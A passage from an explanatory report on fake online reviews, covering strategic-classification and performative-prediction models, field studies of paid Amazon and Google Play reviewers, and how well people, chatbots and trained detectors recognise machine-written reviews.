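It is then optimal for Jury to accept everyone whose *g*(*x*) is above some threshold. The labelled examples help set the threshold, but the ranking comes entirely from the cost function. Without this structure the problem becomes much harder, and for some cost functions even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard.

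Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam, using 7,076 short posts about places from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half the posts were labelled as spam. They assigned each of 15 features a penalty for changing it. The penalty was low for changing the number of words, but high for gaining followers or for removing a web address or phone number, since the spam would lose its purpose without them. Their method beat a standard classifier once the simulated spammers made even small changes, including when the penalties it had learned from were somewhat wrong. However, no real spammers took part, and Hardt and colleagues called their penalty values "rather arbitrary". The reviews in this report also differ from advertising spam, because a fake five-star review doesn't need a web address to serve its purpose.

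Platforms often keep their detectors secret, but Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy fragile because details leak and outsiders can learn from the detector's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studied people who have to estimate a hidden classifier, and found that an operator can be misled by assuming those people's estimates are accurate. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) likewise notes that complete opacity can hurt the institution that chose it. On a review site, secrecy probably makes evasion harder, but it also makes the fraudsters' next move harder to predict.

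### An invented example with three features

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fake review is worth $10 to a fraudster if it isn't removed, and that a platform has collected equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews from before it used a detector.

| Feature | Fakes that have it | Genuine reviews that have it | Accuracy on old data | Cost to disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording copied from another review | 95% | 5% | 95% | $0.10 |
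| Account with no earlier reviews | 90% | 10% | 90% | $1 |
| No record of a purchase | 80% | 20% | 80% | $15 |

The platform flags reviews using whichever single feature works best on its latest batch. We can make its task easier by assuming that it always receives correct labels and that half of all submissions remain fake.

In round 1, the platform flags copied wording. A fraudster earns nothing by submitting a copied review unchanged but makes a $9.90 profit after spending $0.10 to reword it, so all fraudsters reword. The detector now misses every fake and still flags 5% of genuine reviews, so its accuracy drops from 95% to 47.5%.

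In round 2, none of the new fakes has copied wording, so the platform retrains the detector to flag reviews from accounts with no earlier reviews, which is 90% accurate on the new batch. Fraudsters then do best by spending $1 on an established account, which leaves them $9 in profit. They also stop paying for rewording, because copied text no longer gets a review removed. The detector's accuracy drops to 45% as a result.

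**Round 3.** Copied wording is back in 95% of fakes. The platform switches to it again, and the contest returns to round 1.

This cycle repeats forever, like the alternating words in Dalvi's repeated game. The platform never tries purchase records, because one of the other two features always scores higher on the latest batch. If it did, fraudsters without a purchase record would have to spend $15 to earn $10, so they wouldn't, and accuracy would stay at 80%.

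If the percentages were swapped, so that purchase records had 95% accuracy and copied wording 80%, the platform would start with purchase records. Fraudsters would not pay to disguise them, and accuracy would stay at 95%. Purchase records last either way, because whether fraudsters pay for a disguise depends only on its cost and the value of a surviving review. Accuracy on the old data determines only which feature the platform tries first. If a surviving review were worth $20, fraudsters would disguise whichever feature the platform used.

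Flagging any review with at least one of the three features wouldn't help. With the original percentages, fraudsters without a purchase record still couldn't profit, and the 20% who have one could get through for at most $1.10, so the detector would catch the same 80% of fakes. If the features occur independently, it would also flag about 32% of genuine reviews instead of 20%, and accuracy would fall to 74%. The rule that Hardt and colleagues derived avoids this by adding up the prices of each review's good features: $0.10 for original wording, $1 for an established account and $15 for a purchase record. A fake without a purchase record starts at $1.10 or less, and its author will spend less than $10 on adding features, so a threshold of $12 keeps it out. Every review with a purchase record passes, whatever its wording.

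In practice, the prices are hard to know. A seller who refunds customers gets some of the money back through the sale, so a real purchase record might cost that seller far less than $15. The 80% figure also depends on fraudsters continuing to submit reviews that the platform catches. If they gave up instead, every fake in the next batch would have a purchase record, and a platform that retrained on that batch would drop the only feature that worked.

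### Does retraining ever settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining comes to rest. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate and so makes a default more likely. Write θ for a detector's settings, *D*(θ) for the mix of reviews that arrives while the platform uses those settings, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) for the penalty on the detector's decision about a review *Z*. The settings θ\* are a stable point if

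θ\* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ\*)

A detector is performatively stable if no other detector would do better on the reviews that arrive while it is in use, so retraining returns the same detector. The performative optimum is the detector with the lowest penalty when each candidate is scored on the reviews that its *own* use would produce.

A detector is stable if retraining it on current data wouldn't improve it. A stable detector doesn't necessarily catch much, and the best available detector may not be stable. In the invented example, the purchase-record detector has the highest live accuracy of the three single-feature detectors, at 80%. It isn't stable, because fraudsters don't change their copied wording while it is in use, so retraining on those reviews would favour the wording detector. The other two detectors aren't stable either. If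 the percentages are exchanged, the purchase-record detector is both the best and stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if three conditions hold. The penalty must be smooth, with a slope that changes at a limited rate *β*. It must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, by at least *γ*. Finally, the incoming data must respond gently to changes in the detector:

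*ε* < *γ* ÷ *β*

Here *ε* is the most that the mix of reviews can shift per unit change in the settings. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the paper's simplest counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

Fake reviews fit this framework in that fraudsters respond to the detector and the platform retrains on the result. The condition on *ε* is much less plausible. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes a smooth response instead of modelling what people want. But a fraudster deciding whether a $1 disguise is worthwhile may switch all at once, as everyone did in the invented example. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same detector always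 produces the same mix of reviews, which fails if fraudsters remember old tricks or get better writing software.

Recent work has relaxed some of these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a large family of learning methods, those whose long-run error comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, reach a form of stability without a limit on how sharply people respond. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes with two parts, a "stable signal" *s* that doesn't depend on the model and a reaction proportional to the model's last prediction. With *β* now standing for the strength of that reaction, and *δ* for a penalty that the operator puts on large predictions, each round of retraining gives

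new prediction = (*s* + *β* × old prediction) ÷ (1 + *δ*)

This converges whenever *β* lies between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*. Suppose *s* = 1 and *β* = −2, a strong reaction against the prediction. Starting from 0 with no penalty (*δ* = 0), the predictions go 1, −1, 3, −5 and keep swinging wider. With *δ* = 2 they go 0.33, 0.11, 0.26 and settle at 0.2, which is too small but has the right sign. Cautious retraining might therefore help a platform keep relying on features that stay informative, but it couldn't restore the value of a feature that is easy to fake. The example also assumes a reaction proportional to the prediction, which is gentler than a fraudster's yes-or-no decision.

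All of these results assume that the operator sees the true outcomes. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but a platform learns whether a review is fake only if someone checks it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that using only observed labels can misdirect retraining and undermine the guarantee that it converges. The paper's remedy keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point, but it requires a confidence interval for the probability of a positive label. A platform would therefore need reliable bounds on the probability that an unchecked review is fake.

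### When getting caught is useful

Most of these models also assume that a fraudster's only aim is to get past the detector. *Can ML Solve Fake Reviews?* (Maio, Amos and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can't be right for fake reviews. A fraudster who only wanted to evade detection could do so perfectly by copying the whole pattern of genuine reviews, including the complaints, but the business's rating would then stay the same. Fraudsters want to change ratings, rankings and purchases, which limits how closely their reviews can resemble genuine ones.

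A fraudster can also profit from fakes that the detector catches. In a hypothetical case, a restaurant has 80 positive and 20 negative genuine reviews, and its owner submits 30 fake negative ones. If the detector uses only the rating, it can't distinguish the fake negative reviews from the genuine ones. Blocking all 50 negative reviews gets 110 of 130 decisions right, while publishing everything gets 100 right. The most accurate choice therefore removes every genuine complaint, which benefits the owner.

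Maio and colleagues analysed a game of this kind in which the fraudster can write any review and the platform always has the most accurate detector possible. They found that if the platform judges each review once, on arrival, and keeps whatever passes, the fraudster can eventually give the published reviews any mix of content and ratings. If the platform instead stores every review and judges them all again in each round, the fraudster can still influence which ones the platform removes, but can't move the published mix too far from the genuine one. This limit depends on the platform knowing exactly how common each kind of review is among the fakes and among the genuine reviews, which no real platform does.

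## How have fraudsters responded to detectors in practice?

The models in the previous section predict that fraudsters will disguise whatever gets their reviews removed, as long as the disguise costs less than a surviving review is worth. To see what fraudsters do in practice, researchers have joined the groups where sellers recruit reviewers, interviewed people who post fake reviews, and tracked products for weeks. They found many behaviours that make fakes hard to detect, but some of these are ways to save money or win sales that happen to help fraudsters evade detectors. The best evidence that fraudsters adapt to detectors would be a change of method after a removal. Researchers have a little evidence of this kind, and much more testimony from fraudsters about why they work the way they do.

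### How sellers buy reviews from real customers

Sherry He and colleagues sent research assistants into private Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020 to find products whose sellers were asking for reviews. The assistants traced about 1,500 of these products to Amazon, and the team then followed their ratings, reviews, prices and sales ranks. During 2020 the team counted about 23 active groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day. Some people belonged to several groups, so adding up the memberships overstates the number of people involved. Facebook kept deleting groups, but they quickly came back.

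In the usual deal, a group member buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review, and gets the money back through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a cash payment, averaging $6.24. The products already averaged 4.4 stars when the team first saw a request for reviews, slightly more than competing products, though earlier campaigns may have raised that average.

*The Fault in the Stars* (Oak and Shafiq, 2021) surveyed 38 brokers and 36 buyers found through Facebook groups. The brokers lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and earned $4 or $5 per review, and most made about as much from these commissions as from their other income. They worked in teams of 10 to 200, with training slides, video tutorials and leaderboards. The buyers lived in the US, the UK and Canada. All had at least a bachelor's degree, most had discovered the trade through targeted Facebook adverts, and 32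 said they knew they were breaking Amazon's rules.

The trade extends well beyond Amazon. An undercover investigation by the UK consumer group Which? found brokers selling reviews for as little as £4 (*Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*). Singapore's competition regulator has accused one provider of supplying about 100 businesses with machine-written reviews, paid reviewers on Telegram and a dashboard for managing ratings, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026).

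### What a paid review costs and how long it lasts

A seller who refunds a buyer gets most of the price back from Amazon, but loses the product itself, the sales tax and two sets of fees. He and colleagues put the cost of one review at

cost = *P* × (1 − *λ* + *τ* + *f* + *c*) + any cash payment

Here *P* is the product's price, *λ* is the gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs), *τ* is the sales tax rate, *f* is PayPal's fee and *c* is Amazon's commission. Each extra sale to a genuine customer earns the seller *P* × (*λ* − *c*). Without a cash payment, the number of extra sales that pays for one review is therefore

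break-even sales = (1 − *λ* + *τ* + *f* + *c*) ÷ (*λ* − *c*)

He and colleagues calculate the cost of a fake review using a sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and, for many categories, an Amazon commission of 8%. At these rates, one review costs about $19.40 for a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. Each extra sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. At a margin of about 63%, one extra sale is enough. Sellers of shoddy goods therefore tend to recover the cost sooner, since their products are cheap to make.

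In the invented example in the previous section, faking a purchase record cost $15 and a surviving review was worth $10, so nobody did it. Faking a purchase record for the $25 product costs more, but the seller makes a profit by the third extra sale.

Buying reviews worked for a while. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and estimated sales went from about 16 units a week to 20. The same sellers were also cutting prices and advertising more, so the rise in sales alone doesn't prove that the reviews caused it. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He et al. used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of them. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period missed out on the usual boost but otherwise behaved much like the rest. Comparing the two groups showed that the reviews themselves had a large effect on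 sales.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had asked for fakes, compared with 23% on competing products. These percentages don't measure Amazon's recall, because the products had genuine reviews too, and outsiders can't see the fakes that Amazon blocks before they appear. Deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average (the median was 53). The median Facebook campaign lasted only six days, so most sellers had finished buying long before the deletions began.

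A slow detector gives fraudsters little reason to adapt. If Amazon had deleted half of the reviews as soon as sellers had paid for them, each remaining review for the $25 product would have needed to bring in 4.8 extra sales instead of 2.4 to break even, and it would have been worth paying for reviews that were harder to detect. A review deleted seven weeks later may already have brought in enough sales to cover its cost.

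### Why a real purchase defeats several signals at once

A buyer refunded for posting a review passes most of the checks a detector could make. The purchase happened, so Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase". The account belongs to a real person with a history of ordinary shopping. That person wrote the text, so it needn't resemble anyone else's. He and colleagues note that many of these reviewers never used or opened the product. Amazon can't see the refund, which would expose the review as fake, because it goes through PayPal.

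To a shopper looking for long reviews with photos from verified buyers, the reviews that Amazon later deleted would have looked better than the ones it kept. Of the deleted reviews, 98% came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of the others. The deleted reviews were also about a fifth longer and had nearly twice as many photos.

Oak and Shafiq tested how well a detector could work using public information. They took 1,600 products from brokers' lists and 1,600 similar ones sold by Amazon itself, assuming that Amazon had no reason to buy reviews for its own. Their best classifier used features of each product's reviews, such as length, sentiment and spread of ratings, and identified 82% of the products correctly. Its precision was 81%, but they thought a platform would need more than 99% before removing products or banning paying customers. The 82% may also overstate how well the classifier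 detects fraud, because goods that Amazon sells itself could attract different reviews for unrelated reasons. The source of the reviews inflated the scores in Soldner's experiments in a similar way.

Refunded purchases are weak evidence that sellers have adapted to detectors, because sellers would have reason to use them anyway. Each purchase counts as a sale, and sales improve a product's rank. There is better evidence for a smaller habit, which is giving buyers search terms instead of a direct link to the product. Both He's team and Oak and Shafiq report that sellers do this to avoid detection, and one broker said that Amazon might remove reviews by buyers who had followed a link. Sellers may also have a second motive, since a purchase that follows a search may help the product rank for those search terms.

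### What paid reviewers do to avoid deletion

About a third of the brokers and a third of the buyers in Oak and Shafiq's survey mentioned adding photos or videos to a review to keep it from being deleted. Similar shares mentioned posting low ratings for other products so that an account wouldn't look too generous. Others described browsing like an ordinary shopper or waiting before they posted. Two buyers who worked in technology guessed what a machine-learning model would measure and adjusted their behaviour to suit.

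This is good evidence of what fraudsters intend, but much weaker evidence that their tactics work or that Amazon's detector checks for what they think it does. For example, the reviews Amazon deleted in He's data had more photos. Fakes might have more photos to begin with, so photos may still help an individual fake survive, but they clearly don't guarantee it.

The low ratings also hurt sellers who had no part in the scheme. Eleven buyers said they had given negative reviews to products they had bought honestly, even when the product was good. Nobody paid for these reviews or refunded the purchases, so even a researcher with every refund record would label the reviews genuine.

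Some brokers chose reviewers based on which reviews had been deleted in the past. Twenty-four brokers reported that when a product lost reviews, the missing ones had all come from one type of account, and 31 strongly preferred reviewers with the other type. The brokers may have misread the pattern, because the two types of account probably differ in other ways.

Oak and Shafiq also checked the brokers' products every week for six weeks. Nearly half lost no reviews. Among the products with a clear pattern, 32 lost reviews and then gained a wave of new ones, and 29 went through repeated rounds of deletion and replacement. Twenty-six lost reviews and didn't try to recover them, and 20 disappeared from Amazon.

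The timing suggests that sellers were responding to deletions, though Oak and Shafiq inferred the new campaigns from review counts, which genuine customers also affect. A seller who replaces ten deleted reviews with ten more of the same kind has reacted to the detector without disguising anything it measures, so retraining it wouldn't help. The platform would need to delete reviews faster or make each deletion cost the seller more.

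### Teams and individuals on app stores

App stores have a similar trade, with developers in place of sellers. Bogdan Carbunar, a computer scientist at Florida International University, and several colleagues have recruited the people who post the reviews and asked them to identify their accounts, which gives much more reliable labels than a platform's filter. In *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018), 23 workers each revealed 22 to 86 Google Play accounts they controlled.

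*The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play* (Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews with 18 fraud workers and on 1,164 accounts collected from 39 others. Those accounts had posted 21,767 reviews of 6,362 apps. Some workers belonged to organised teams that ran many invented accounts, and one team of 13 claimed to have 80,000. Others recruited "organic" reviewers, the trade's term for people who post paid reviews from their own phones and personal accounts. One company claimed to coordinate 15,000 of these reviewers through WhatsApp and Facebook. Some workers used both methods.

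A team that sends the same 15 accounts to app after app creates an obvious pattern in the reviewer network. Organic reviewers, by contrast, mix paid reviews with honest ones of apps they use, and they're less likely to post together. One organiser said the company used real people partly because their normal behaviour made the accounts look authentic, without the reviewers needing any special strategy to avoid detection.

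Because Rahman and colleagues had both interviews and accounts, they could compare what workers in this trade claim with what others in it do.

| Tactic | What the 18 interviewed workers said | What the 39 other workers' accounts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing reviews out | 16 had seen jobs that set a daily number of reviews | Some workers spread reviews through the day; others posted in bursts |
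| Varying which accounts post together | 8 chose accounts at random or by how well their reviews had survived | 25 had used at least half of their accounts on the same set of apps |
| Adding lower ratings | 3 did so to avoid detection | 95.5% of reviews gave four or five stars |

Many workers clearly didn't bother with a disguise, most likely because they didn't need one. All 18 interviewed workers said that Google had deleted some of their reviews, but most put the share below 5%. Ninety per cent of the 1,164 accounts were still active a year after the workers revealed them.

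Some of the evidence that workers adapted to detection is strong. One worker reported tracking which reviews Google removed and choosing accounts for the next job by how well their earlier reviews had survived. If true, this is a direct response to the detector. Another guaranteed reviews for about a week and replaced any that Google deleted, which makes up for lost reviews rather than disguising them. Several advised developers not to order many reviews a day because Google might notice, even though ordering fewer makes a campaign take longer.

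Prices also suggest that some fraudsters use single-use accounts to evade detectors, not out of laziness. Workers charged $2.16 per review on average, but two reported charging $8 and $10 for a review from an account that they would create for the job and then abandon. Developers asked for these reviews because they believed that Google's detector couldn't judge an account with no history. The same tactic would probably backfire on Yelp, where the filter appears to treat new users' reviews as more suspicious.

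It is less clear whether fraudsters choose review length to evade detectors. Some workers said they kept reviews to a few words so that Google would have nothing to match, and 63% of the collected reviews had ten words or fewer. But short reviews are also quicker to write, which matters when each one pays $2. On Amazon, brokers ask for long reviews with pictures. The two groups could be adapting to different detectors, or Amazon reviewers could just be doing more work because a refund on a product such as a vacuum cleaner is worth more than $2.

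One worker said their team voted down an app's negative reviews, hoping Google's filter would remove them. This was an attempt to cause false positives against honest reviewers, and it required no fake reviews.

*Camouflage is NOT easy* reports that fraudsters change their behaviour to pass as genuine reviewers, but it doesn't show that change happening. It presents a detector for these fraudsters in Tencent's app store. The detector starts with a small group of accounts whose text and behaviour make them almost certainly fraudulent, then searches the reviewer network for accounts with similar connections. Its precision reached at least 95%, so accounts that look ordinary can still have suspicious connections. But those accounts may always have looked ordinary, and precision doesn't measure how many camouflaged accounts the detector missed.

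The other study, *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019), concerns fake downloads rather than reviews. Operators of two Android app markets told its interviewers that fraudsters kept adapting and easily got past filters based on fixed rules. The operators ran these filters, so they were well placed to know, but they may also have preferred to blame clever fraudsters rather than a poor filter.

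### Brokers, coordinated groups and new products in 2026

The trade in fake reviews was still flourishing in October 2026, when the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a competition-policy group, published *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026). The study describes sellers recruiting reviewers much as He's team had seen six years earlier, often through Facebook. It also describes specialist websites that coordinate people or bots. Osborne concludes that brokers have kept up with tougher detection through increasingly sophisticated evasion.

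That may well be right, but the trade's survival doesn't prove it. Brokers could also survive because platforms don't try hard enough, a possibility Osborne also raises. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, though it has made no finding against the company. Amazon says it invests in detection and has taken brokers to court. The older field data fit weak enforcement at least as well as skilled evasion. Amazon took months to delete many reviews, and only 20 of the 1,600 products that Oak and Shafiq tracked over six weeks disappeared in that time.

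In *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (March 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe groups that organise in private channels, review the same products at different times, and sometimes pair a high rating with negative text. They present these tactics as deliberate ways to evade detectors, but take them from earlier research. They tested a new detector on data from Amazon and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social and shopping platform, where it was 89.8% and 88.3% accurate respectively. They didn't observe a group changing its behaviour after a removal.

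The interviews with app-store workers support the idea that some fraudsters stagger their reviews on purpose. It is less clear whether fraudsters use private channels because of detectors, since a broker has to recruit people somewhere and would be unlikely to advertise on Amazon even if it had no detector. Either way, the platform can see the reviews but not the conversations that arranged them.

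Zhang and colleagues also point out that newly launched products are hard for detectors to assess, even when fraudsters make no effort to evade them. A new product has few reviews, so its network consists of only the product and a handful of reviewers linked to it. That gives a detector little to compare, and a fake group can easily supply most of the early reviews. Sellers could exploit this by buying reviews at launch, but few in He's sample did. Of about 1,500 products, only 94 had sellers who asked for fake reviews in the product's first month on Amazon, and 17 in its first week. Those figures come from 2019 and 2020, and sellers may since have started buying reviews sooner after launch.

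## Can a detector still rely on the text of a review?

When a product is new, a detector can't learn much from its small network of reviewers and has to rely more on the text of their reviews. That was easier when people wrote all reviews, but software can now write ones that most readers can't tell from a customer's. A detector trained on one program's output can often recognise other reviews by that program. However, a machine-written review isn't necessarily fake, and people still write many fakes by hand.

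### From word statistics to GPT-3

*The Enemy in Your Own Camp* (Hovy, 2016) looked at what would happen if fraudsters used software to write reviews. The program chose each word using statistics about the words before it, taken from Trustpilot reviews. When half of the reviews were machine-written, a detector that used only words had an F1 of 73% to 76%. This F1 appears to measure how well the detector recognised genuine reviews, in which case calling every review genuine would have scored 67%. People did no better in a separate test on 200 reviews, half of them machine-written. They answered "real" 87% of the time and had an F1 of about 65%.

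Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, trained a neural network on Yelp restaurant reviews and tested its output on a detector. The detector had been trained on Yelp's filtered reviews and used 77 measures of style and vocabulary. It flagged 58% of the machine-written reviews, but its precision was only 18%, which implies that it also flagged about 35% of the genuine ones. Plagiarism software set to pass 95% of genuine reviews also passed 96% of the machine-written ones. Readers caught only 16% of the machine-written reviews, and in a second survey they rated the ones they missed almost as useful as genuine reviews (3.15 out of 5, against 3.28).

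Yao and colleagues did find a detector that worked. It used two language models, one trained on machine-written reviews and one on genuine reviews, and checked which better predicted the characters in each new review. Its F1 was 98% with 120,000 training examples of each kind, and 80% with 1,000 of each. They expected this advantage to last, because a fraudster would have to train a much larger network to weaken the detector even slightly. But fraudsters no longer have to train a network themselves, because they can use one that a large company has already built.

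In *Combat AI With AI*, Gambetti and Han (2023) tested one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-3. They had it write 12,000 restaurant reviews, each based on a genuine review by a member of Yelp's "Elite" programme for trusted reviewers. Eighty people looked at pairs of reviews and picked out the machine-written one 57% of the time. A detector trained on reviews from the same collection got 95.5% right, compared with 77% for OpenAI's general-purpose detector.

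### Can chatbots spot what people miss?

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, repeated the test with a newer model and also asked chatbots to judge the reviews. They took 25 reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and had ChatGPT-o1 write 25 more. They asked 288 UK adults to label each review as human-written or AI-generated, and had seven language models do the same three times per review.

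| Judge | Human-written reviews recognised | Machine-written reviews caught |
|---|---|---|
| 288 people | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

Guessing would get 50% right, and people averaged 50.8%. Meng and colleagues put the models' accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. (The lowest figure is for Gemma, whose results in the table work out at 43%.)

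The higher a review's rating, the more likely people were to call it machine-written, whether or not it was. They therefore tended to catch positive fakes, but they also mistook positive reviews by real customers for fakes and missed negative fakes. Most of the models labelled nearly everything human-written, and ChatGPT-o1 hardly ever identified its own reviews as machine-written. The models also tended to label longer reviews human-written, which made them more accurate on human-written reviews and less accurate on machine-written ones. Both people and models were overconfident, with average confidence of 67% and 86% respectively.

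Meng and colleagues conclude that neither humans nor machines can distinguish such reviews. Their experiment supports this for people and for chatbots not trained for the task. It didn't test a detector trained on ChatGPT-o1's writing, the kind that did well in the earlier studies. It also used only 50 reviews, and all seven models tested are now old, so current ones might do better.

Trained detectors still get very high scores on text that resembles their training data. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) reports an F1 of 99.98% on machine-written reviews of businesses and services on Google. Performance dropped on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from RAID, a standard test collection. Some of that drop may come from the change of subject. But a platform can't choose which program fraudsters use to write reviews, so its detector will often have to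 judge text unlike its training data.

### How many published reviews are machine-written?

Gambetti and Han ran their detector on 131,266 Yelp reviews that had passed the site's filter, all posted since 2021 by people outside the Elite programme. The detector flagged 8.48% of them at the threshold that had worked best in testing, and 0.10% at the strictest.

The 8.48% is probably much too high. The detector's test results imply that it wrongly flags about 4% of human-written reviews, which could account for nearly half of the 8.48%. It may also have made more mistakes here than in testing, because all its examples of human writing came from Elite members. The reviews it flagged were little more than half as long as the others and used fewer difficult words, so many may have come from ordinary customers, who write less than Elite members do.

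Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, found a better way to allow for such mistakes by running a commercial detector, ZeroGPT, on reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants in July 2022 and 2.3% a year later, after a peak of about 3.5%. The share it flagged among Amazon reviews of cameras and related products rose from about 3% to 6%.

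Most of the early flags were probably mistakes, since few people then had such tools. The rise, about 1 percentage point on Yelp and 3 on Amazon, is therefore more informative than the total. Even that may be too low, because the detector must have missed some machine-written reviews. Knight and colleagues also left out 23% of the Yelp reviews because they were too short to score.

Pangram, which sells a detector, also published an estimate, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, based on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products. It classed about 5% of reviews of baby and beauty products as AI-generated, and 74% of the flagged reviews gave five stars. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding a problem, and the reviews on a best-seller's front page aren't typical of the whole site.

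Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for changes in reviewing instead of machine-like wording. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared the weeks before and after each date on which OpenAI cut prices or released a model. Their control group was verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience. Relative to verified reviews, the one-star share of unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the five-star share fell by 0.46.

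Lerman and colleagues think businesses were using the new models to attack their rivals. That is plausible, but the data don't show who wrote the reviews. Dissatisfied customers might also have found it easier to write a complaint, or Trustpilot's filter might have started to let different reviews through. The method picks up only short-term changes, so it can't show how many reviews are machine-written in total.

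### Machine-written reviews can be genuine

These estimates count machine-written reviews, some of which come from honest customers. Amazon and Trustpilot let people use AI to help describe a genuine experience, while Yelp wants reviewers to do their own writing, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* An honest review written with AI could therefore be acceptable on Amazon but break Yelp's rules.

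Suppose that a platform receives 1,000 reviews, with these invented numbers:

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Fake | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The 720 are ordinary customers' reviews. The 80 might include a complaint about a kettle from someone who isn't confident in English and asked a chatbot to tidy it up. The 140 would include the five-star reviews that refunded Amazon buyers write themselves. The 60 would resemble the reviews in a 2024 FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing tool. ABC News reported that, according to the FTC, some subscribers had used Rytr to produce hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for garage door repair companies and other businesses.

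A detector that recognised AI writing perfectly would flag 140 reviews, of which 60 are fake. Its precision at detecting fake reviews would be 43% and its recall 30%. Its accuracy would be 78%, lower than the 80% it would get by flagging nothing. If AI use spread to 180 of the fakes and 320 of the genuine reviews, recall would rise to 90%, but precision would fall to 36%.

Researchers often treat "AI-generated" and "fake" as the same label. Meng and colleagues counted human-written reviews as "real" without checking whether the 25 Amazon reviewers were honest. The "fake" reviews that Gambetti and Han generated with GPT-3 largely repeated what genuine customers had said. Pangram says it is illegal in the US to leave AI-generated reviews, but the FTC's rule bans reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, and an honest customer's AI-polished review doesn't do that.

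Readers seem to care more about whether a review is based on a real experience than about who wrote it. In experiments by Knight and colleagues, people thought less of a review if they were told that AI had written it, whether or not it had. This effect largely disappeared when they were also told that the review was based on a verified experience.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that sorts academic peer reviews into human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated, and mislabels fewer than 3.5% of the polished ones as AI-generated. It considers the points a review makes as well as its style, because different AI models tend to make similar points about the same paper. A 30-word review of a kettle makes far fewer points, so the method might not work as well there. Even if it did, it wouldn't show whether the review was fake, because a kettle's owner can let AI write the whole review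 and a paid reviewer can use AI only to fix the spelling.

### What cheap text changes

Jindal and Liu used copied wording as their sign of a fake, which was useful because writing something new took work. Yao and colleagues cite earlier research that found a human-written fake on Yelp cost $1 to $10, and the advertisements they sampled averaged $19.60. By July 2024, OpenAI was charging $0.0006 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for text from GPT-4o mini, according to prices collected by Lerman and colleagues. At that rate, a 100-word review costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Fraudsters who can generate a new review for every account have little reason to reuse an old one, so searching for duplicates will increasingly catch only careless fraudsters.

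Writing the text is only part of the cost of a fake review, though. In the invented example of three features, free rewording would save a fraudster only $0.10, while a purchase record would still cost $15. Refunded buyers on Amazon already write their own reviews, so AI saves the sellers who refund them almost nothing. Cheap text probably matters most on sites where people can post reviews without buying anything.

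The Trustpilot results fit this account. Ratings changed mainly after new models came out, and price cuts alone had little effect. Generating text may already have cost so little that a further cut made no difference, while a better model could still write a more convincing complaint. However, this comparison rests on only a few dates.

Lerman and colleagues also expected AI to make a business's reviews more alike, but found no significant change. Either the machine-written reviews were varied, or there were too few of them to affect the average.

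### Text alongside other evidence

Text can still help a detector that has other evidence to compare it with. Hovy gave each machine-written review a profile with an age, a sex and a business category. Randomly chosen profiles often clashed with the text. For example, one supposed hotel review praised a delivery of printer toner. With these random profiles, adding the profile to the text raised the detector's F1 from 73% to 88%. When the profile fitted the text, F1 rose only from 76% to 77%. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that text and behaviour together worked better than either alone on Yelp reviews.

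A platform can also compare the text with its own records. A review that describes six months of use is suspect if the parcel arrived two days ago, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

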